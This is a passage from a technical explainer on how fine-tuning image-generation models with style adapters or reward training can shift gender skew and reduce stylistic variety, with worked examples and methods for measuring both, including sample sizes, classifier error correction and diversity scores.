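$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert \epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', c') \rVert^2$$

The left-hand term is the usual error on the tuning set. The right-hand term is the same error on pictures made by the base model, with the caption $c'$ "a dog". The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the base model's pictures count, and Ruiz and colleagues used 1.

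An idealised example shows what this could do for gender. Suppose that 90% of the people in a tuning set are women, that the base model draws 30% women for "a person", and that both sets of pictures have exactly that caption. Minimising the combined error is then the same as training on one pool that contains both sets, and the share of women after a perfect fit is

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{set}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{base}}}{1 + \lambda} = \frac{0.9 + 0.3}{2} = 0.6$$

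Doubling $\lambda$ would bring it down to 50%, and halving it would raise it to 70%.

But in practice, only the user's images have the trigger word in their captions, so a flexible enough model can fit both those images and the base model's pictures without compromise.

| Prompt | Pictures that train it directly | Women after a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| "a person", if both sets used this caption | Both sets | 60% |
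| "a person, V style" | Tuning set | 90% |
| "a person" | Base model's pictures | 30% |
| "an engineer, V style" | Neither | Unknown |

The protection therefore applies mainly to "a person", whereas users of a style adapter mostly write prompts that contain the trigger word.

Measurements on DreamBooth fit this account fairly well. Ruiz and colleagues trained the image model Imagen on 15 subjects with and without the extra term. With the term, the score for how closely random members of the class resembled the trained subject fell from 0.664 to 0.493. Diversity among pictures of the subject itself, generated from prompts with the identifier, rose only from 0.371 to 0.391, and likeness to the subject fell slightly. The small gain in diversity suggests that some protection carries over through the shared word "dog".

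Prior preservation also preserves the base model's faults. If 30% of the people the model draws are women, about 30% of the people in its 1,000 pictures will be too. Using more balanced photographs from elsewhere could help, but it may also cause visible defects. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) reports such defects in a failed attempt to use two outside photo collections, one of portraits and one of people in suits. The photographs were apparently too unlike what the model already drew for the class word. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) found that even the standard method sometimes made pictures of ordinary class members worse.

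Laria and colleagues used prior preservation in their DreamBooth tests, and it didn't stop changes from spreading. A small alteration worked much better. For pictures without the new concept, they trained the network to match the base model's noise estimate instead of the true noise. This directly penalises any departure from the base model, but still lets the output change for prompts with the trigger word. It would also preserve the base model's gender skew.

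### Which noise levels do the damage

The model settles an image's layout before its details, so it matters which noise levels an adapter is trained on. In *T-LoRA*, Soboleva, Alanov and colleagues (2025) trained separate adapters for Stable Diffusion XL on different parts of the noise scale, which runs from 0 (clean) to 1,000 (pure noise).

Training only on the noisiest steps, from 800 to 1,000, made the adapters overfit quickly. They memorised poses and backgrounds, and the pictures followed their prompts less well. Training on steps 500 to 800 gave richer scenes but lost the object's overall shape, so that a boot came out too short. Training on steps below 500 produced pictures that followed the prompts best but lost both the object's shape and its fine details. The noisiest steps therefore can't simply be left out.

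To address this, the researchers gave the adapter less capacity at high noise. A mask switches off part of its rank there and restores it as the picture becomes clearer. At a maximum rank of 64, the prompt-matching score rose from 0.232 with an ordinary adapter to 0.256, while likeness to the trained object barely changed (0.901 against 0.900).

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *APT*, reached a partly different conclusion. They divided the scale into ten bins and compared the tuned model's training error $L^{\text{tuned}}$ with the base model's error $L^{\text{base}}$ in each bin:

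$$\gamma_t = 1 - e^{-T\left(\bar{L}_t^{\text{base}} - \bar{L}_t^{\text{tuned}}\right)}$$

The bars mark running averages, and $T$ is the total number of noise steps. The indicator $\gamma_t$ is 0 when the tuned model does no better than the base model on the training images, and approaches 1 as the tuned model's advantage grows. $\gamma_t$ rose most at low noise, where Soboleva and colleagues saw the least risk.

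These findings probably concern different kinds of memorising. Low noise leaves the composition visible, so only texture and small details remain to be memorised. Chae and colleagues also saw layouts become fixed in the early, noisy steps, and they shifted, rotated and shrank the training images to prevent this. The indicator measures differences in error, which may not match how much a viewer would notice. A person's pose and position are coarse features, and apparent gender is at least partly a coarse feature too, so the noisy steps are the more likely source of a gender shift, though neither study counted women and men.

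The examples in *APT* show how overfitting reduces the variety of a model's pictures. Asked for a photo of a backpack, the base model often adds a person wearing it. After fine-tuning with DreamBooth, the model tended to show the backpack alone, in close-up. It also did poorly with requested styles, such as sneakers in an Impressionist painting. On a measure of how much of the base model's range survived, where 1 is best, DreamBooth scored 0.608 and the paper's new method scored 0.738. In a blind comparison, 20 people chose the new method's pictures 56.1% of the time, DreamBooth's 22.8%, and a third method's 21.1%.

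A tuned model can draw fewer people overall, which complicates measuring gender. The gender split among the remaining people might change merely because certain kinds of scene have disappeared.

### What one picture or one artist teaches

When a model is tuned on a single style image, everything in that image appears in the whole tuning set. If the image is a portrait of a woman, the set is 100% women, with one pose and one room. After Sohn and colleagues trained a model on a single image, a house from it kept appearing in the pictures the model generated. They used Muse, which fills in a grid of picture elements instead of using diffusion, so the problem isn't specific to diffusion models.

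To address this, Sohn and colleagues trained twice. They picked about ten outputs that had the style without the house and trained a new adapter on those. Choosing by hand took about three minutes per style, but the choices could weaken or shift the style. The same approach might work for gender if someone selected outputs with varied people, but they didn't try that.

Later work tends to avoid training on a single image. Huang (2025), in *Expanding the Content-Style Frontier*, used three to five pictures per style because earlier studies had found that models trained on one often copy its content. *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward* (2026) presents a network that predicts a style adapter from reference pictures. The network is trained on groups of images that share a style but differ in content, with a caption that describes only the target picture, so copying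 an object from the references would increase the error.

A larger set helps only if the additional pictures differ in the right ways. *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson, 2024) shows that adapters trained on different sets of one artist's work can learn similar things. The researchers trained 30 adapters for each of 140 artists, using 15 randomly chosen works for each adapter. Two sets by the same artist overlapped by 37% on average. The researchers then grouped the adapters by their weights alone.

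For adapters not used to build the map, the groups matched the artists with a score of 96.5%, where 0% is random grouping and 100% is a perfect match. The best method based on the original paintings scored 89.0%. Adapters for a teacher and an apprentice with similar styles also ended up close together.

So different samples of an artist's work change the weights in much the same way. "Style" here means anything that distinguishes one artist from another, including favourite subjects as well as brushwork. If the harbour painter nearly always seats women indoors, a model trained on another random 15 paintings will probably learn to do the same. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't test which features of the paintings the weights encode.

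The choice of layers made a large difference. Grouping by the feedforward layers, which process each part of the picture separately, scored 96.5% in a separate validation test. Self-attention layers scored 94.8%, and cross-attention layers only 67.3%. The low cross-attention score could be partly due to the setup, since those layers connect words to the picture and every adapter used a different random trigger word. Zaleska and colleagues found that a figure's eventual gender was also easier to read after self-attention than after cross-attention. If style and gender depend on some of the same layers, an adapter may have trouble changing one without changing the other.

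### Training toward a score

Some developers fine-tune on a reward model's scores instead of a tuning set. The image model generates a group of pictures for one prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes pictures that scored above the group's average more likely. This repeats with the updated model.

If an adapter perfectly fits a training set in which 90% of the images show women, it draws women 90% of the time for the matching caption, and the loss doesn't push that share higher. Training on a score sets no target proportion, so if pictures of women score slightly higher, drawing women more often keeps raising the average score.

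Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, derive the best possible result with this penalty:

$$\pi^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(x \mid c)\, e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

The probability of a picture $x$ for prompt $c$ is its probability under the base model multiplied by an exponential of its reward $r$. The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

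The exponential can turn a small preference into a large skew. As an invented example, suppose the base model draws women in 30% of its pictures, and the reward model scores every picture of a woman 0.6 and every picture of a man 0.5. The best result has 54% women with $\beta = 0.1$, 76% with $\beta = 0.05$, and 98% with $\beta = 0.02$. If the reward model preferred men by the same amount, women would nearly disappear at $\beta = 0.02$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring picture remains, provided no other picture ties with it.

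Liu and colleagues measured a large loss of variety in two versions of Stable Diffusion trained toward PickScore, as the table shows. DreamSim diversity measures how different the pictures look from one another, and the Vendi score is roughly the number of effectively distinct pictures.

| Model | Training | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | Reward (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None (base model) | 0.748 | 79.0 | 0.265 |
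| | Reward only | 0.380 | 36.9 | 0.593 |
| | Reward with penalty | 0.415 | 43.7 | 0.550 |
| | DRIFT | 0.570 | 44.9 | 0.919 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None (base model) | 0.647 | 72.7 | 0.173 |
| | Reward only | 0.376 | 36.2 | 0.735 |
| | Reward with penalty | 0.401 | 39.1 | 0.741 |
| | DRIFT | 0.469 | 44.0 | 0.913 |

Reward training cut the effective number of distinct pictures by about half in both models, and the penalty recovered little of that loss. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the penalty acting only on pictures that the current model generates. Once the model stops drawing an unusual kind of picture, that kind no longer appears in the training groups, and nothing pushes the model to draw it again.

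The proposed method, DRIFT, adds a bonus for variety within each group, adds noise to the prompts during training, and leaves out pictures that are far from the rest of the group. It achieved higher rewards and more variety than ordinary reward training. Because the bonus uses DreamSim, the Vendi score is the fairer test of variety, and DRIFT still lost about 40% of the base model's variety on that score. The study didn't measure gender. A model that produces only one kind of picture for "an engineer" will usually produce engineers of one gender, though the gender split could stay the same if the remaining pictures happened to be mixed.

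### Choices that affect the result

For most people training a style adapter, the tuning images and their captions matter more than any technical setting. A larger set makes it harder for the model to memorise individual pictures, but it doesn't correct a bias the pictures share, so forty paintings with 90% women push the model toward the same gender ratio as ten with 90% women. Captions should name anything that varies between pictures or shouldn't be part of the style, including gender, pose and setting, although the evidence that this helps with gender is indirect.

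The number of training steps has to suit the size of the image set. At one picture per step, a network trained for 1,000 steps trains on each painting 25 times if the set has 40, but more than 300 times if it has three. *ConsiStyle* (2025) reports that an adapter trained on three content images and three style images overfitted at the recommended 1,000 steps, and that 500 steps sometimes gave better results. Saving the adapter every hundred steps or so lets the user choose the earliest version that has learned the style.

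A higher rank lets an adapter learn more of both the style and everything else in the training images. In single-image tests by Soboleva and colleagues, raising an ordinary adapter's rank from 4 to 64 improved its likeness score from 0.890 to 0.901, with nearly all of the gain by rank 16. The prompt-matching score fell from 0.250 to 0.232, mostly after rank 16. These tests used subjects such as toys and pets, and a painter's style might need a higher rank.

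The effect also depends on which weights the training changes. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* compared methods on a model whose gender ratios had been corrected. Full fine-tuning and DoRA, a variant of LoRA, undid more of the correction than LoRA or DreamBooth did. Full fine-tuning shifted the gender ratio by 0.20 for both "CEO" and "farmer". The paper attributes the difference to LoRA leaving the original weights frozen, which limits how much the model can change. That explanation fits DreamBooth less well, since its standard form retrains every layer.

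A more selective option is to train style and content in different layers. *CRAFT-LoRA* (2026) does this by marking parts of the prompt as content ("a person") or style ("water-color style"), and the user can set the strength of each separately. But the markers only cover content that someone has described. If the training prompts for a set of portraits never mention women, the sitters' gender could still end up in the style layers.

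## Measuring gender skew before and after fine-tuning

After training the harbour adapter, its maker can give the base and adapted models the same prompts and count the women and men in the pictures. The result also depends on the wording of the prompts, the generation settings, the number of pictures and the software that labels them, so a careless maker can mistake the effect of any of these for an effect of the adapter.

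### A protocol for comparing two models

Four runs separate the main effects.

| Model | Prompt | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base | "a portrait of an engineer" | The starting point |
| Base | "an oil portrait of an engineer" | The effect of asking for a painting |
| Adapted | "a portrait of an engineer" | Changes without the trigger word |
| Adapted | "a portrait of an engineer, V style" | Normal use of the adapter |

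The oil-portrait run matters because the base model may generate different people when the prompt asks for a painting. Suppose women make up 10% of the engineers it generates by default, 25% in oil portraits, and 30% in oil portraits with the painter's adapter. Of the 20-point increase, 15 points come from the medium and five from the adapter.

Each role needs several prompt wordings, since small changes to a neutral prompt can greatly change the measured gender split. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion pictures. Women made up 22.6% of the pictures from "A photo with the face of one person" and 54.8% of those from "A photo with the face of a person".

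*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas et al., 2026) introduces a tool that looks for such wordings. A language model writes a prompt word by word, and small classifiers trained on the image model's internal activations steer it toward words that push the image toward one gender. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The tool also found prompts that skewed images toward men in a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had fine-tuned to balance gender. Men made up 49% of that model's images from hand-written prompts and 76% from the tool's prompts.

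The tool searches for extremes, so 76% is not what an ordinary user would see. A list of prompts fixed before the test gives a fairer estimate, and a search can then look for extremes the list missed. For the harbour adapter, the list should include roles that appear in the paintings (such as trades and housework), roles that don't (such as engineers and judges), and "a person" with no role.

Everything except the weights should stay the same, including the number of steps, the guidance scale, the image size and the sampler (the procedure that removes the noise). When Roos and colleagues asked an unchanged Stable Diffusion 2.1 model for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of steps, the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with more steps. In smaller models that they trained on deliberately skewed images, a higher guidance scale also increased the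 skew. If the adapter's instructions recommend unusual settings, the base model should run with those settings too.

Both models should also start from the same noise. Setting a LoRA adapter's strength to zero is a simple way to check the setup, because the adapted model should then reproduce the base model's pictures.

### How many pictures

A share estimated from $n$ pictures has a 95% margin of error of roughly

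$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of women. The margin is widest near 50%.

| Pictures per model | Margin on one share near 50% | Margin on the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±31 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | ±6 points |
| 2,000 | ±2 points | ±3 points |

Twenty pictures per model can reveal only a very large shift in gender skew. Five hundred per prompt is a reasonable and practical default. Seshadri and colleagues needed about 3.5 seconds per picture on one graphics card. At that speed, generating 500 pictures for each of ten prompts in each of the four runs would take about 19 hours.

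The formula fails when a share is close to 0% or 100%. Roos and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson method, which calculates the interval from exact binomial probabilities. If a batch contains no women, the interval is 0% to 31% for 10 pictures and 0% to 0.7% for 500.

Using the same starting noise can narrow the margin on a difference, because each picture from the base model then has a partner. Let $b$ be the number of pairs that change from a man to a woman and $c$ the number that change from a woman to a man. The change in the share of women is $(b-c)/n$, with a margin of

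$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that the number of pictures showing women rises from 150 to 175 out of 500 after fine-tuning, because 35 pictures change from a man to a woman and 10 change from a woman to a man. The share of women rises by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.6 points, so the change is probably real. If we treated the pictures as two unrelated batches instead of matched pairs, the margin would be nearly 6 points and the test would be inconclusive. Pairing helps less if fine-tuning changes the pictures so much that the two in each pair no longer resemble each other.

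All of these margins describe one prompt, so they cover the randomness of the noise but not the choice of wording, which can matter more. To generalize to neutral prompts, the tester should calculate the change for each prompt and put an interval around the average. If the tester checks 62 occupations separately with a 5% error rate, about three will show a "significant" change even if the adapter did nothing.

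It also helps to decide beforehand how large a change would matter. Smith and colleagues found that many audits measure the distance from an ideal, such as a 50/50 split, without setting a threshold for failure.

### The amplification formula

The study by Seshadri and colleagues remains a useful template for such a comparison, although it compares a base model with its original training data. They chose 62 occupations and wrote four prompts for each: "A photo of the face of" the worker, "A portrait photo of" the worker, and a photo of the worker "smiling" or "at work". They generated 500 images per prompt with both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, or 124,000 per model. They also took 500 training images per occupation whose captions mentioned it, and used CLIP to label both sets.

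They measured amplification for each occupation and prompt as

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated pictures and $T$ is the percentage among the training images. A positive $A$ means that the output is further from parity than the training images are.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an average amplification of 12.57 points when measured against all captions that mentioned the occupation. But about 60% of those captions stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. For engineers, leaving out the captions that state a gender lowers $T$ from 25% to 10%, the same as $G$, so $A$ falls from 40 − 25 = 15 points to 40 − 40 = 0.

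Gender words were not the only mismatch. Captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or a local association, whereas the model responded to the prompt with national leaders. To correct for this, the researchers used a separate language model to pick the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. These included "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan". The two corrections work best together:

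| Training images used for comparison | SD 1.4, average | SD 1.5, average | SD 1.4, "face" prompt | SD 1.4, "portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions with the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

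So about two thirds of the apparent amplification came from comparing unlike things. The rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but not for "portrait" and "at work". In a last experiment, the researchers used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Some of this drop is trivial, because captions that specify a gender usually produce images of that gender. For captions without gender words, average amplification was 2.05 points.

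The corrections show that the model mostly copied a skew already present in images with similar captions. They don't make the output more balanced, and a user who types "an engineer" still gets women 10% of the time.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 had more training than version 1.4 on LAION-Aesthetics, the part of the training data selected for visual appeal. Its average amplification was 0.5 to 0.8 points lower in all four comparisons, though its amplification for the "face" prompt was slightly higher each time. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because the differences are small and amplification was measured against the wider training data rather than the aesthetic subset. Still, it counts against assuming that more training on attractive images must increase gender skew.

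### Later results on amplification

Later researchers avoided the caption problem by training image models without text, and they reached different answers. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 58.3% of the faces are female. They trained models with different numbers of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into more abstract features, and generated 10,000 pictures. The share of female faces was 59.7% with two blocks, 62.8% with four and 71.2% with six. A wider two-block model with about as many weights as the six-block one stayed at 59.2%, so depth seems to matter more than size. Hakemi and colleagues propose that a deeper model merges similar training examples into broader patterns, and that the majority dominates each pattern.

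Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, also trained models on CelebA and found much smaller changes. They ran the same classifier on real and generated images to keep the labelling consistent. The average shift between data and output was 0.71 points for attributes with a fairly clear dividing line, including "Male", and 3.25 points for graded attributes such as "Attractive" and "Young". Many faces lie close to the classifier's cut-off for "Attractive", so a slight change in the images moves many of them across it.

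The two findings may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues changed the width of their models, while Hakemi and colleagues changed the depth. Amplification still seems to depend on model design, and the sampling results show that it also depends on generation settings. A LoRA adapter doesn't change the number of layers, so neither study can be used to predict its effect.

### The formula applied to an adapter

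An adapter's measured effect on gender skew again depends on the baseline. In a hypothetical example, women make up 30% of the people in the base model's images, 90% of those in the tuning set and 80% of those in the adapted model's images.

| Baseline | Distance of the baseline from 50% | Distance of the adapted model from 50% | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (30% women) | 20 points | 30 points | +10 points |
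| Tuning set (90% women) | 40 points | 30 points | −10 points |

The adapter's output was more biased than the base model's but less biased than the adapter's training images, so a tester should report both comparisons.

The formula also understates the largest change because it ignores direction. The share of women rose by 50 points, but $A$ counts only 10 of them. Seshadri and colleagues would have left this case out, since they excluded occupations that leaned toward men in one set and toward women in the other. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, nine occupations reversed in this way for all four prompts. One was "painter", where women made up 52.6% of the training images and an average of 17.5% of the generated ones. Such exclusions may matter little in a study of 62 occupations. But an adapter trained mostly on women could easily move the share of women past 50% for many prompts, so a tester should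 always report the plain change in that share next to $A$.

Small samples also inflate the measured skew. A perfectly balanced model rarely produces an exact 50/50 split, and because the formula takes the absolute value, deviations in either direction count as skew. The average false skew is about 2 points with 500 pictures and about 9 with 20. Generating fewer pictures with the adapter than with the base model could therefore make the adapter appear to amplify skew when it doesn't.

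### How style can mislead a classifier

Suppose that a style adapter draws exactly as many women as men. The classifier correctly labels 98% of the women, but it also labels 30% of the men as women, perhaps because loose brushwork hides their beards. The measured share of women is then

$$0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.64$$

If the classifier makes almost no errors on the base model's photographic images, the measured share of women will rise from 50% to 64% even though the actual share hasn't changed. Using the same classifier for both models doesn't prevent this, because its error rate differs between photographs and paintings.

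The error can also be in the opposite direction. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested three widely used gender classifiers on 26,400 faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 when the prompt gave only race and gender. The last column shows what each classifier would report for a set that is actually half women.

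| Classifier | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Reported share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 96.8% | 98.9% | 49% |
| InsightFace | 80.9% | 87.5% | 47% |
| DeepFace | 51.1% | 99.6% | 26% |

DeepFace correctly identified the gender of 68.7% of "happy" women but only 11.3% of "unhappy" ones. An adapter trained on melancholy portraits might therefore seem to produce fewer women even if it only changed their expressions. DeepFace also did worse on Black women (32.5% correct) than on women overall. Doh and colleagues treated the gender in the prompt as the correct label, so some of these errors may be images that didn't match the prompt.

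If the error rates are known, a simple formula can remove their effect. Let $m$ be the measured share of women, $s$ the proportion of women labelled correctly and $f$ the proportion of men labelled as women. The true share is

$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.64 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30) = 0.50.

Teo and colleagues use this correction in a method called CLEAM, which also calculates an interval. They tested it on hand-labelled pictures. In one set from StyleGAN2, an older face generator, 64.2% of the faces were female. A classifier that correctly labelled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men gave a figure of 53.2%, which CLEAM corrected to 63.6%. Even a classifier with about 97% accuracy was off by roughly 3 points. Several published improvements in fairness were smaller than the measurement errors they found.

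A classifier with high accuracy can still misestimate the share of women, because even a low error rate on the larger group can distort the count of the smaller one. Women made up 18.6% of Stable Diffusion pictures of "an individual". CLIP gave an estimate of 20.3% despite an average accuracy of 98.7%, while CLEAM gave 18.7%. CLIP's estimate was too high because it mislabelled a few men in every hundred, and most of the pictures showed men.

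The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the error rates. Teo and colleagues estimated CLIP's error rates on real celebrity photographs, which worked because the generated faces also looked like photographs. Rates from photographs would be useless for the harbour adapter, so people need to label the adapter's own pictures to estimate the error rates.

A modest number of labels also leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the 30% error rate comes from 100 pictures of men, its margin of error is about 9 points either way. The corrected share could then be from 42% to 56%, before adding the uncertainty in the 64%. CLEAM's interval doesn't include the uncertainty in the error rates, because the method treats them as known.

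### Checking the labels by hand

For the hand check, two people should label a random sample from every run without knowing which model or prompt produced each picture. They may recognise the adapted model by its style, so it helps to mix in the base model's oil portraits. The labellers also need an "unclear" option.

Seshadri and colleagues ran such a check with seven people and 200 images, and CLIP matched the majority's judgment in 98% of cases. This result is reassuring for photographs but doesn't apply to an adapter that generates paintings.

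A random sample can contain too few pictures of one gender to give a reliable error rate. If women make up 10% of the pictures, a sample of 200 has only about 20 women. It is often better to sample separately from the pictures the classifier labelled as women and those it labelled as men. In the 64% example, about 77% of the pictures labelled as women would really show women, as would 3% of those labelled as men. Weighting these percentages by the size of each group gives 50% again, without a separate estimate of $s$ and $f$. The tester has to repeat this for each model because the percentages change with the true share of women.

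Human labels are also an imperfect reference. *NPRportrait 1.0* (2020) applied 11 artistic rendering methods to 60 portrait photographs. Two of the methods, neural style transfer and a sketch technique, substantially changed the gender, age, ethnicity and attractiveness that viewers perceived. When labellers disagree about a painted figure's gender, the figure may not have a readable one.

Pictures in which the person's gender is unreadable should be reported as a separate category. Suppose gender is readable in 400 of 500 pictures, and 240 of those show women. The share of women is usually calculated from the readable pictures alone, which gives 60%, but the share among all 500 could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on the gender of the other 100 people.

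### Roles and sexualised depiction

To measure how women and men are portrayed as well as how many appear, the tester can code each figure's activity, pose, clothing and setting with the categories used for the tuning set, then compare the base model's women with the adapted model's women, and do the same for men. Suppose the base model draws 150 women among 500 engineers, 45 of them sitting, and the adapted model draws 400 women, 280 of them sitting. The share of women who sit has risen from 30% to 70%, which the tester would miss by counting only women and men.

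Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, developed an automatic way to compare whole images. They wrote prompts in sets of three that differed only in the gender word, such as "person", "woman" and "man", and generated all three images from the same noise. They then measured whether the neutral image was more similar to the feminine or the masculine one. In three versions of Stable Diffusion, it was consistently closer to the masculine one. On one measure of visual similarity, version 1.4 scored 0.576 between the neutral and masculine images and 0.543 between the neutral and feminine ones.

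Objects named in the prompt appeared at similar rates for women and men, but objects the model added by itself did not. For example, changing the gender word in the prompt could change which musical instrument appeared in the picture.

The same sets of three prompts would work for an adapter, with "an engineer, V style", "a female engineer, V style" and "a male engineer, V style". A strong style makes all three pictures look more alike, so all the similarity scores will probably rise. It is more useful to measure the gap between the neutral picture's similarity to the female picture and its similarity to the male picture, and to check whether that gap changes sign after fine-tuning.

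Prompts used to measure sexualised depiction should state the subject's gender. Otherwise, a change in the number of women can look like a change in how the model portrays them. Suppose a filter for sexual content flags 10% of the pictures of women and 2% of the pictures of men, and the adapter changes neither rate. If the share of women rises from 30% to 80%, the overall rate still rises from 4.4% to 8.4%.

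Unequal rates like these occur in practice. Doh and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts that asked only for a front photo of a person with a trait such as "intelligent" or "unhappy". In both versions, the generated women showed more bare skin than the generated men, particularly around the neck, shoulders and chest. Filters also flagged the women more often.

Filters of this kind are less reliable on art. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* ran three of them on its collection of WikiArt nudes. All three flagged the same 81 works as unsafe, of which 75 showed a female body and 11 a male one. Some of that imbalance comes from the collection, where women outnumber men four to one. Results also varied by artist, with all three filters flagging 11 of 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. An adapter's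 style could therefore raise or lower the score even if the figures wear just as much as before.

Attractiveness scores have similar problems. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), the attractiveness classifier was wrong for 22.7% of female faces and 9.3% of male ones. The researchers reduced the effect of these errors by comparing each group only with its own neutral baseline. An adapter test can do the same by comparing the adapted model's women with the base model's women, ideally in oil portraits from both. Because attractiveness and sexualisation are matters of degree, the average score or the full spread is more informative than the share of pictures above a cut-off. Blind human ratings of a sample are still useful, since a painting style can shift every automatic score at once.

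## Measuring the loss of stylistic diversity

The harbour adapter could leave the split of women and men unchanged and still produce the same lamplit room every time. Its maker can only notice this by comparing the pictures with one another. A model can lose stylistic diversity in three ways, each of which can occur without the others. Pictures from a single prompt may look alike. Pictures from different prompts may share one palette and layout, even when they show a market, a forest and a kitchen. The model may also no longer produce other styles when a prompt names them.

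### A test for each problem

| Question | Prompts for the adapted model | Sign of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Does one prompt give similar pictures? | "a market square, V style", 40 times | The 40 pictures differ less than the base model's |
| Do different prompts give similar pictures? | 40 subjects, each with "V style" | The subjects look more alike than in the base model |
| Can the model still draw rival styles? | "a market square as pixel art", "a market square in watercolour" | The pictures match the named style less well |
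| Does the style leak? | "a market square" | The pictures take on the painter's colours or strokes |

For the two kinds of prompt that contain V, the base model should draw oil paintings of the same subjects, as in the test for gender skew. For the other two kinds, both models get the same prompt. Liu and colleagues measured the loss of variety under reward training using 40 pictures for each of 40 prompts, with the same starting noise for every model. A set of that size is enough for both V-style tests.

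Variety within a prompt and variety across prompts need separate scores. An adapter that had memorised one composition per subject would produce 40 identical images of a market and 40 identical images of a forest, but the two sets would still look very different from each other. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how models depict different cultures, measures variety separately among images of a single cultural artefact and across the whole category.

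*DIMCIM* (2025) distinguishes the variety a model shows by default from the variety it can produce on request. A model that always draws round cookies for "image of a cookie" may still draw a star-shaped one when asked. A user can get around a narrow default by writing a longer prompt, but that doesn't help if the model has lost the ability to draw the variation.

The rival-style test needs a style score, and a common choice is CSD, a network trained to group WikiArt works by artist that scores the similarity of any two pictures. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, checked it on 1,799 works by 91 artists. For 23 of the artists, CSD typically scored their works as less similar to each other than to some other artist's works. Delacroix's works, for example, scored closer to Goya's than to each other. With about 20 works per artist, only two of these reversals were statistically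 clear, but the confused pairs shared recognisable traditions, such as Russian landscape painting. Averaging over an artist's whole set of works, as most evaluations do, reduced the reversals to 15, and a correction for artists who score high against many others reduced them to four.

CSD is therefore probably good enough to show whether a model can still draw pixel art, but unreliable for telling the harbour painter from a contemporary with a similar style. Reporting the change from the base model's score is also safer than reporting the score itself, because the same score can mean different things for different artists.

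### Average distance

The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between two pictures in a set of $n$:

$$\bar d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j)$$

Eight pictures make 28 pairs, and 40 make 780. The distance $d$ often comes from LPIPS, which runs both pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the network's responses at each position. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (2026) gives the formula as

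$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,y) = \sum_{\ell,c} a_{\ell c} \frac{\lVert \hat f_{\ell c}(x) - \hat f_{\ell c}(y) \rVert^2}{H_\ell W_\ell}$$

Here $\hat f_{\ell c}$ is a map of where feature $c$ appears in layer $\ell$, $H_\ell$ and $W_\ell$ are the map's height and width, and $a_{\ell c}$ is a learned weight. The distance compares maps position by position, so moving a boat from the left of the harbour to the right increases it even if the style and subject stay the same.

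DreamSim converts each picture into a single list of numbers and compares the lists. Its developers tuned it on people's judgments of which pictures look alike. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) uses it to measure similarities that lie between fine texture and overall subject.

Scores from different studies are often not comparable. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, average the cosine distance between DreamSim embeddings, while Liu and colleagues average the squared Euclidean distance. For embeddings scaled to length one, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so a score of 0.3 in the first study can mean the same as 0.6 in the second.

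### The Vendi score

An average distance can't distinguish a few very different looks from many slightly different ones. *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced a measure that can, using an idea from ecology. A forest with 20 species of tree isn't very diverse if nearly every tree is an oak, so ecologists calculate an effective number of species that accounts for how common each one is.

For pictures, the software builds a matrix $K$ that holds the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical pictures and 0 for completely unlike ones. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, so they can play the role of the species' shares. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

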